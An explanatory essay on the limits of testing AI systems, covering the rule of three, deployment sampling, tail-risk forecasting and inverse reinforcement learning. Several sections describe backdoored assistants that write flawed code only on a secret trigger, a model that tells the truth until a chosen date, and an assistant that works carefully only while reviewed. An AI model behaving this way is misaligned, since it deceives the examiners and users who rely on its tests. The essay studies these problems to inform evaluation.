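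The helper did the hard part, which was finding the counterexample. In practice nobody can do this perfectly, so testers use a conformance test instead, and the exponential growth returns. This can still work for modest systems. Researchers learned the FreeBSD model from a sealed system in this general way. Users who report an AI system's failures do part of the helper's job, but they can report a failure only after it happens, and they can't confirm that the examiner's model is now right.

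The teaching dimension of a class of systems measures how few tests could identify a system in it if the tests were chosen as well as possible. A teacher who knows which system is being tested could use examples, each consisting of an input and the system's answer, to show someone who knows only the class which system it is. Each system has a smallest number of examples that rules out all the others in the class. The teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers.

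For the class from the million-input argument, with one safe system and a million others that each fail on a single input, the teaching dimension is a million. One example is enough to identify any of the bad systems, but identifying the safe one takes all million, even though the teacher knows it is safe. Agarwal's threshold systems, which output 1 for any number above their threshold and 0 otherwise, need far fewer examples. If the possible thresholds are 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, two examples are enough to identify any of them. For a threshold of 0.37, the teacher shows that the system outputs 0 for 0.37 and 1 for 0.38.

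An examiner without a teacher can find the threshold in seven questions by halving the range each time, and seven is the fewest yes-or-no questions that can always distinguish 101 candidates. By the same arithmetic, 27 questions could identify one of 100 million locks, but almost every code fails to open a given lock, and each failure rules out only one candidate. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how many one answer can rule out.

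Most examiners also don't need to identify the system. An examiner who only wants to know whether the threshold is above some limit doesn't have to find its exact value.

### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal argues that no examiner of AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where "tractable" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Any two are possible together. Tools like Reluplex are sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Faster tools calculate limits on a network's output over a restricted region, so they are sound but leave inputs outside that region uncertified. A benchmark is quick to run and passes every system that meets it, including any that are bad in ways it doesn't measure.

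The computational argument for the trilemma relies on the NP-completeness and undecidability results for checking programs and networks. The informational argument is that a tractable examiner can ask only finitely many questions, and by assumption, any finite set of questions leaves some aligned system indistinguishable from a misaligned one.

Agarwal's threshold systems, which count as aligned up to a threshold of 0.05, illustrate the second argument poorly. A single question about 0.05 separates the system with threshold 0.04 from the one with threshold 0.06. An examiner who certifies exactly the systems that output 1 for 0.05 never certifies a misaligned system. The examiner wrongly fails only a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05, which counts as aligned but outputs 0. On a computer, where numbers have limited precision, the examiner can remove this exception by asking about the next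 number above 0.05 instead.

The paper also gives a formal bound, in which Agarwal gets around the problem by choosing the limit after the questions. With n questions, at least one gap between them is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Agarwal puts the limit in the middle of that gap, so a sound examiner has to fail all the aligned systems in the gap's lower half. The bound holds for an examiner who didn't know the limit and fixed every question in advance. Ten fixed questions leave a gap of at least 1/11, but an examiner who halves the remaining range with each question can use ten to narrow the threshold to a range 1/1,024 wide. The bound may still describe a real mistake, which is to run the tests before deciding what counts as acceptable.

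The information argument has another gap. The paper defines the examiner as receiving the system itself, but the proof assumes it learns only from the answers to questions. An examiner who could read the threshold from the program wouldn't need to ask questions.

The paper's experiment illustrates this. Agarwal trained a small network, with 32 units in its middle layer, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region, then applied a fast method that calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the output. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Each certified box contains infinitely many inputs if we treat them as exact numbers, and the method covered all of them, which no finite list of questions could do. The inconclusive results may only mean that the calculated limits were loose, in which case dividing the larger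 boxes into smaller ones could help.

The information argument does work for black-box tests of the class with one bad input. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, no finite number of tests is enough. How much the trilemma limits testing in practice therefore depends on whether real assistants are more like thresholds or combination locks.

### Endlessly many rules fit the same data

Philosophers have a more general version of this problem. In 1955 Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a paper on deep learning, defines it as green before some time t or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every green emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds after t.

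Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a similar puzzle about following a rule, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic points out that all your earlier sums also fit "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic asks what fact about your past shows that you meant addition by "plus". An examiner can test a system on 68 plus 57, but another version of quus will depart from addition at the first number nobody has tried.

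In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Arvan (2025) uses this to argue that alignment research is attempting the impossible. Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the system gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. All the data up to that date fit both rules. The date has now passed without any AI gaining such power, but anyone can write a new rule with a later date. Infinitely many such misaligned rules fit any set of test results, so Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best give an illusion of safety. Arvan makes the same claim about research into a model's inner workings, since that evidence is also finite.

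Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of results, but the same problem applies to every other prediction from experience. A bridge's inspection records so far fit the prediction that it will carry traffic safely until next Tuesday and then collapse, yet engineers still certify bridges. If this problem made it impossible to reliably align an AI, it would also make it impossible to reliably build a bridge. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats the riddle as a question for science in general, namely why scientists accept some models as legitimate and reject others that fit the data equally well.

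Arvan's own remedy is to influence AI systems as we influence people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This remedy has the same problem. We expect deterrence to work because it has worked before, but its record so far also fits a rule under which it stops working tomorrow.

Far more misaligned rules than aligned ones fit the data, but this doesn't show that a system is probably misaligned. It would if training were equally likely to produce each rule, as a lottery draw is equally likely to pick each ticket, but training favours some rules over others. Networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples often do well on new examples, even though most of the functions that fit the training examples do badly on new ones. Many researchers once expected these networks to memorise the training examples and do badly too. Since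 they often do well, training must favour some of the functions that fit over others.

The examiner therefore needs to know which functions training makes likely. Goodman argued that simplicity depends on the language we use, so answering "simple ones" doesn't settle the question. Let "bleen" be the opposite of grue, meaning blue first and green later. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains that someone who grew up with these two words would find "all emeralds are grue" simple. To state our rule that all emeralds are green, they would have to say that emeralds are grue before 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards. For a trained network, however, what counts as simple also depends on the network's design and the training method, which favour some functions over others. Researchers can find out which by experiment.

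The findings so far are not entirely reassuring, because adversarial examples show that a network can label ordinary pictures as people do while relying on quite different features. These examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong label. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, people notice that green things are alike because recognising them was useful to our ancestors, and a network has no such history. The reply to Arvan therefore shows that the examiner has to learn about a model's training as well as its test results, but it doesn't show that a well-tested model is safe.

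Arvan also points to models that have misbehaved in public, such as Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot, which threatened to kill a philosophy professor. But Sydney misbehaved within months of its release, when it had no power over anyone. This is better evidence of too little testing than of a system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to misbehave.

An examiner can't observe next year's emeralds today, but can test how an AI assistant responds to next year's date by giving it a false one, provided the assistant learns the date from its input. A test can then find a rule that changes on a certain date, just as it can find one that changes with any other trigger the examiner can supply. This doesn't help if the trigger is something the examiner can't convincingly fake, such as real power over people.

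### Counting the states of a language model

Moore's result depends on a limit on the number of states. A real AI system always has one, because computers have finite memory, but Peleska (2008) notes that it is far too large for this kind of testing to be practical.

For a language model with fixed weights, the state is the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If the window holds a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it can be filled in 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> different ways. States that always behave alike count as one, and most differences between the texts presumably don't matter, since moving a comma rarely changes what an assistant does. Nobody knows how many states would remain. Even a very small number might not help, because the combination lock had only eight states.

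Assuming that hidden states are close to familiar ones doesn't obviously help either. A trigger could depend on words at both ends of a million-token context, so an examiner who explores two or three steps from ordinary use would miss it. All these results are also about machines that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an examiner may have to repeat each test many times.

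An assistant that starts each conversation with an empty context has a reliable reset, but it loses this if it saves notes for later sessions. One megabyte of notes allows 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> states, and a trigger can arrive in parts, one per session, over several weeks. The examiner can delete the notes before every test, but would then be testing a new assistant, not the one with months of notes that the company will be using. If the notes can grow without limit, so can the number of states, and the examiner again has a machine of unknown size to test.

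However, the examiner may be able to read the notes. Lee and Yannakakis show that if a machine reliably reports its current state on request, the examiner only has to try each input once in each state. Notes report only part of an assistant's state, and the examiner may misread them, but they reveal more than the examiner could learn from Moore's sealed machine. An examiner who can also write the notes doesn't have to wait months for them to build up. If the company restricts the notes to ten yes-or-no settings, there are only 1,024 possible sets of notes, and the examiner can start a test from each one.

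## How many tests does it take to rule out rare failures?

A company that can't show that its coding assistant never writes flawed code may settle for showing that it rarely does. This is much easier, because the examiner only has to test the assistant on a random sample of the kind of requests it will receive and count the flawed answers. As in an opinion poll, accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible requests.

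### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a fraction p of the assistant's answers contain a flaw. One random test finds no flaw with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all find none with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so an assistant with a flaw rate above 3/n would fail at least one of the n tests more than 95% of the time. If all n tests find no flaw, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

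After 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 answers. This is consistent with the million-input argument, in which a system with a single bad input usually passed 10,000 tests. That system fails on one request in a million, well below the limit, so an examiner who reports the limit isn't claiming to have ruled that system out.

The rule also gives the number of tests needed to catch a failure that occurs at a given rate. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tests takes 2,996 tests to catch with 95% probability and 4,606 with 99% probability.

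If a company runs n tests on each of twenty assistants whose flaw rates are all exactly 3/n, it should expect one of them to pass every test. "95% confidence" therefore does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. A developer who keeps adjusting a model and retesting it until it passes can also get a clean result by luck. The tests must also be independent, so 10,000 rewordings of one request can't replace 10,000 random requests. If one flaw turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

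### A billion requests a day

Three flaws in 10,000 answers may be tolerable for one company, but a model that answers a billion requests a day could have the same clean record and still write 300,000 flawed answers daily. To bring the limit down to one flawed answer a day, the examiner would need three billion clean tests, which is three days' worth of requests. In general, showing that a system will average less than one failure over a given number of requests takes about three times that many tests, with no failures.

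This may be feasible for a single customer. If the company's programmers send 250,000 requests a year, 750,000 clean tests would limit the expected number of flaws to one a year. But a reviewer who spent one minute grading each of three billion answers would need about 5,700 years, so the examiner has to grade them with software. If the software misses half of all flaws, the limit doubles to 6/n.

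Engineers have faced this problem in aircraft control. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

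Fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft standard after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

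Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A coding assistant at one company is somewhat like this because the examiner can run many copies at once, but a model that receives a billion requests a day is not.

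Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

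### Waymo's 271 million miles

Sometimes deployment provides the test sample. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, which means Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

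These figures come from the operator, but they are based on crash reports that US regulators require and publish. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* and found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

In three cities, Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or a death at all, so the rule of three applies directly:

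| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest rate consistent with no crashes (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the upper limit on the cars' crash rate is far below the human rate. In Atlanta, the limit is above the human rate, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. They would have had none about 15% of the time, so the cars' perfect record in Atlanta doesn't yet show that they are safer than human drivers there.

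This evidence is much stronger than anything an examiner could have gathered on a test track, because the cars drove in real traffic and were compared with the human crash rate, which is high enough to measure. Showing that the cars crash less often than 0.21 times per million miles takes only about 14 million miles without a crash. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

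The sample also became available only after the cars were carrying passengers, so it couldn't have justified the decision to let them start. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment for that decision. The sample also pools many versions of Waymo's software, while the rule of three strictly applies to one unchanging system. And crashes are much easier to notice than a hijackable database query, which may go undetected for years.

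### When the tests don't resemble the use

The comparison covers city streets, not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. More miles there won't show how the cars handle a blizzard. A system's failure rate depends on the situations it meets, and the rule of three bounds that rate only for situations like those in the sample.

Srivastava calculates how badly this can mislead an examiner. Suppose a safe assistant and an unsafe one behave identically except when a trigger is present, such as code that belongs to a particular bank. The trigger appears in a fraction ε of test requests and in at least a fraction δ of requests after deployment. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The examiner runs m random tests and then estimates the average harm in deployment. Whatever method the examiner uses, the expected error for at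 least one of the two assistants is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

For example, let the bank's code appear in one test request in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), and let the examiner run 10,000 tests. The company turns out to do a fifth of its work for that bank (δ = 0.2), and the unsafe assistant always writes a flaw there (L = 1). The argument then goes as follows:

1. All 10,000 tests miss the trigger with probability 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 90%.
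2. When they do, the transcript looks the same for both assistants, so the examiner has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The true flaw rates are 0 and 0.2, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 0.1 on average across the two.

The formula gives an error of about 0.045, while the three steps give about 0.09, because Srivastava's proof uses a slightly cruder version of the last step. Both are far larger than the rule of three's limit, which is 0.0003 after 10,000 clean tests. That limit is correct for the test requests, where the unsafe assistant fails only once in 100,000, but in deployment its failure rate is more than 600 times the limit.

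The examiner would need about 300,000 tests of the same kind for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, but only 14 if the requests came from the company's real work. Knowing what the company will use the assistant for therefore helps far more than enlarging the sample.

The bound assumes that the unsafe assistant shows no sign of the problem on ordinary requests. Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers.

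### An examiner who chooses the questions

A sensible examiner who knew the company's clients would add code from each of them to the random tests, and would find the bank's trigger almost immediately. Srivastava also proves a bound for examiners who choose each question based on earlier answers, but it is much weaker than it might appear.

In that proof, triggers are chosen randomly, and each request has the same small chance ε of being one. No choice of questions can improve the odds, so the probability that m questions include a trigger is at most mε. The error is therefore at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above, this bound is about 0.000002, or 20,000 times smaller than 0.045.

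The error is so small because the lottery also applies to deployment. If each request has a chance ε of being a trigger, then on average a fraction ε of deployment requests are triggers too. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make triggers rare in testing but common in use. It therefore doesn't show that a careful examiner would miss a danger that users will meet every day.

Srivastava gets that result with cryptography. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger only if a secret function turns the second part into the first. Someone in the deployment environment has a key for running this function backwards, so they can make every input a trigger. An examiner without the key has practically no chance of finding a trigger. This works only if the examiner can't run the function forwards either, since otherwise they could create a trigger by picking any second part and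 calculating the matching first part.

When the function is kept secret, the cryptography seems to add little, because a long random password hidden in the assistant would have the same effect, like the combination lock's code. In both cases, somebody has to know the secret and use it after deployment. That is a serious concern if a saboteur trained the assistant, but it is no reason to expect ordinary testing to miss ordinary faults.

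In Srivastava's last, more hopeful result, the examiner has a probe, a tool that predicts from the system's internal activity whether a trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when there is a trigger and when there isn't, about 62,000 deployment samples and the same number of test samples are supposed to be enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05, with 95% confidence.

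This assumes most of what the examiner lacks: a working probe, knowledge of its accuracy, and samples from deployment. An examiner who had deployment requests could instead run the assistant on them and grade the answers. By the same kind of calculation, about 740 graded answers would give the same accuracy without a probe.

The proof also treats every test sample as contributing to its estimate of the harm triggers do. If triggers appear once in 100,000 test requests, 62,000 samples will more likely than not contain no triggers.

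### Borrowing yesterday's requests

Developers can approximate deployment samples before a release by reusing requests that people sent to an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and used another model to grade the result. After release, they compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates.

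OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

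Assuming that misbehaviour rates would stay the same as in the previous model also worked well. The simulation did not beat this method overall, though it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

So realistic requests narrow the gap between ε and δ. They don't cover uses that the new model makes possible for the first time, since no old conversation contains them. Sample size also limits the method, which OpenAI says can't measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but at a billion conversations a day it would happen about 100 times daily.

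### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

To go beyond the rule of three, an examiner needs more information from each test than whether the answer was clean or flawed. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, one of these models, complied with only 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

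*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures in much larger deployments. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the request produces the bad behaviour. It estimates this probability for each test request, then extends the trend in the ten highest values to requests too rare to appear in the tests.

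Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, although the examiner has never seen a probability close to that.

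Jones and colleagues fit a straight line between the logarithm of the number of requests and the score −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution.

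The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, usually by measuring the probability of one particular forbidden answer. When 900 requests were used to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests were too low 72% of the time.

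Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen once a year or once a week. The forecast is also sensitive to which ten requests in the sample are riskiest. In the example above, if the riskiest request in 1,000 had been a third as likely to produce the failure, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about a fifth as high.

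Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, so their method has the same problem as the bank. Even small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues found that a harmless-looking paraphrase could raise one model's chance of complying with a request from about one in a million to 19%. They also made forecasts for unseen requests, using the model's weights to help estimate the probabilities with less computation, but the unseen set was only 2.3 times larger than the tested set.

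Researchers can also change the model so that the forecasts work better. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* does this by fine-tuning a model until a forecast from a small set of tasks matches the model's worst result on a larger set.

Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests is a million-fold increase. They argue that this is only a little further along the same line, because the scale is logarithmic. That is true if the line stays straight, but checking whether it does would take about a billion requests, and the method was meant to avoid running that many.

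The line is most plausible when risk rises gradually from one request to the next, as it does when a model has learned to refuse harmful requests but refuses some more firmly than others. With a hidden trigger, risk may not rise gradually. If the assistant writes a flaw every time it sees the bank's name and never otherwise, every test without the name has an elicitation probability of zero, so the ten highest values are all zero and there is no trend to extend. The same is true of a system that chooses to fail only in situations that the tests don't include.

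## Can a system's goals be inferred from its choices?

The company can learn from sampling how often its assistant will fail on requests like those sampled. Knowing the assistant's goal would also help the company predict the assistant's behavior in situations unlike any in the sample.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to situations or outcomes, and a program learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to infer the reward function, but usually a great many reward functions would fit the same policy.

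### Two goals behind the same choices

Suppose that during the examination a reviewer checks every page of code the assistant writes and rejects any page with a flaw. The assistant can work carefully and produce a secure page, or work quickly and leave a flaw. One possible reward function, "protect customers", gives 10 points when a secure page goes into use and deducts 10 when a flawed page does. Another, "win approval", gives 10 points whenever the reviewer approves a page. Both also deduct 2 points for the effort of working carefully. A third, "indifference", neither gives nor deducts points for anything, including effort.

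| Reward function | Careful work, approved | Quick work, rejected | Quick work, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect customers | 8 | 0 | −10 |
| Win approval | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reviewer never approves flawed work, so the examiner never sees the situation in the last column. In the other two situations, "protect customers" and "win approval" both favour careful work by 8 points to 0, so an assistant with either goal works carefully every time.

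Then the company starts using the assistant and, to save money, approves every page unread. Careful work still scores higher under "protect customers", by 8 points to −10, but quick work now scores higher under "win approval", by 10 points to 8. The examiner could not have distinguished the two reward functions by testing any number of extra pages with the strict reviewer, because both give the same score to everything that can happen under that reviewer. An indifferent assistant is even harder to rule out. It has no reason to prefer either kind of work, so it might work carefully throughout the examination and do anything afterwards.

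### What the choices leave open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the formal problem in 2000, showed which reward functions fit a given policy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates Ng and Russell's theorem as a set of inequalities requiring that, in every situation, the action the system takes lead to at least as much total reward as any other action. The example has only one inequality, that careful, approved work scores at least as much as quick, rejected work, so quick, approved work can have any score.

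Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every score doesn't change the system's choices, and Amin and Singh compare such rescaling to counting money in cents instead of dollars. Adding 5 points to every step also leaves the choices unchanged if the process never ends. If the system can end the process early, the extra points might lead it to prolong the work.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also leaves the best policy as it was. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount rate γ makes a point one step from now worth γ points today. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the assistant goes from a request to a finished draft to a submitted page. The finished draft has a potential of 10, and everything else has a potential of 0. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 points for finishing the draft. It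 subtracts 10 points for submitting it one step later, which are worth 9 points when the draft is finished, so the two changes cancel. Anyone who read this reward function would think the assistant liked finishing drafts and disliked submitting them, but it would behave exactly as before.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much about a system's goals remains undetermined when it chooses partly at random but picks better actions more often. Such a system reveals more than one that always picks the best action, because the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one action to another. For example, an examiner who knows how random the system's choices are, and sees it pick careful work three times as often as quick work, can calculate that careful work is worth about 1.1 points more on a suitable scale.

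Even so, an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the frequencies reveal only the sum of the two. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever future value the examiner assigns to each situation, exactly one reward function will produce the observed policy. With 1,000 situations and five actions in each, a reward function consists of 5,000 numbers. The policy fixes 4,000 of them and leaves 1,000 free.

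*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, and one of its theorems shows how badly an inferred reward function can transfer to a new environment. Suppose an AI assistant can install an update or wait, and waiting scores 0. In the tests, half of all updates work and half cause a crash. One reward function gives 4 points for a working update and −2 for a crash. Another gives −6 for a working update and 8 for a crash. Both average 1 point per update, so both lead the assistant to install.

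Now suppose that 90% of updates crash on the company's own computers. Installing averages −1.4 points under the first reward function and 6.6 under the second, so one assistant waits and the other keeps installing updates that usually crash the system. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the outcome probabilities change, for any average scores we pick for the actions, some reward function fits the old choices and produces those scores. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on which outcome follows an action and that the examiner learns only from choices in the old environment. An examiner who could offer the assistant a choice between a certain crash and a certain success would immediately learn which it preferred.

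### A system that may be bad at getting what it wants

So far the examiner has known how the system turns its reward function into choices: it either always takes the best action or errs at random to a known degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a description of this process a behavioural model, and note that models of human behaviour are always partly wrong. They cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward function and a better model led to smaller ones.

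Systematic mistakes make it hardest to infer goals from choices. For example, the assistant might write secure queries in short files but regularly leave a flaw in very long ones. It may want secure code but lose track in long files, or it may never lose track and want flaws in long files, where people are less likely to find them. Both explanations fit every choice it makes. An examiner who assumes that mistakes are random will lean towards the second, because random mistakes wouldn't be concentrated in long files.

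In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of behaviour can establish a system's goals if the examiner assumes nothing about its rationality. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the policy.

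If the assistant always works carefully, for example, it could be any of these:

- a perfect maximiser that scores 1 for careful work and 0 for quick work
- a perfect minimiser that scores −1 for careful work and 0 for quick work, and always takes the action with the lowest score
- a system that follows the fixed rule "work carefully" and has no goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the minimiser, far-fetched as it seems, by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Suppose the shortest program for the assistant's policy has 1,000 lines. Running the planner on the reward function in any correct pair produces that policy, so no correct pair can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. The maximiser, the minimiser and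 the rule-follower each take only a few more lines than that, so they are all about as simple as a correct pair can be. Whatever the sensible pair is, putting a minus sign in front of both its parts gives the opposite goal and adds almost nothing to the length.

This shows that simplicity can't single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that simplicity counts against it, because a sensible account of a person has to contain much detail that the person's behaviour doesn't settle. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to specify how much of each price was bias. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. The claim that simplicity counts against the sensible pair is a conjecture, and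 it is less convincing for some machines than for people. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a short formula has an obvious planner and reward function, which together may well be the shortest description of how it plays. The sensible pair and its negative would then be equally simple.

The theorem also weakens a certificate less than it may seem to, because it assumes that the observer already knows the entire policy. An examiner who knew the entire policy could determine whether the assistant will behave well in every situation it may meet (the behaviour claim) without considering its goals. The maximiser, the minimiser and the rule-follower do the same thing in every situation, so the company is equally safe with any of them.

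The difference matters once the system changes. Suppose a new version has the same goal but no longer loses track in long files. The old flaws will disappear if they were mistakes, but if they served the assistant's goal, they will stay and may become harder to spot.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative", and think that a few may be enough to infer the rest from data. An examiner might assume, for instance, that a flaw was a mistake if the assistant fixes it as soon as someone points it out. This seems sensible, but an assistant that wanted the flaw might also fix it once caught.

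Another approach is to study the planner separately, on tasks where the goal is known. Skalse and Abate describe one attempt to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in two steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. With an AI assistant, an examiner can easily begin by giving it a goal, such as finding every misspelled variable in files of different lengths. If it leaves as many misspellings as security flaws in long files, that supports the innocent explanation, provided it plans equally well for every goal.

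The examiner may also have evidence other than behaviour. A developer knows which behaviour training rewarded, whereas nobody has a record of how a person's goals came about. The developer may also be able to look inside the model. Training records aren't conclusive, since a strict reviewer would have rewarded the system equally whether its goal was to protect customers or to win approval.

### Letting the examiner choose the situations

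Watching a system in more than one environment helps a great deal if the examiner can assume that the system is rational. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. The examiner can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which shows that it values y and roughly how much.

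They call the remaining freedom to rescale or shift the rewards "representational", and ignore it because it never affects a choice in any environment they consider. They call ambiguity that another environment could resolve "experimental", and show that an examiner who can build any environment can remove it with surprisingly few experiments:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two situations, to stay in one or move to the other. One experiment can do this for many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best situation. Find the worst in the same way.
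2. For every other situation, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. The odds show where the situation lies between the two extremes.

With 1,000 situations, finding the best takes about ten experiments, finding the worst takes another ten, and placing all the others to within 1% of the range takes seven more. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations.

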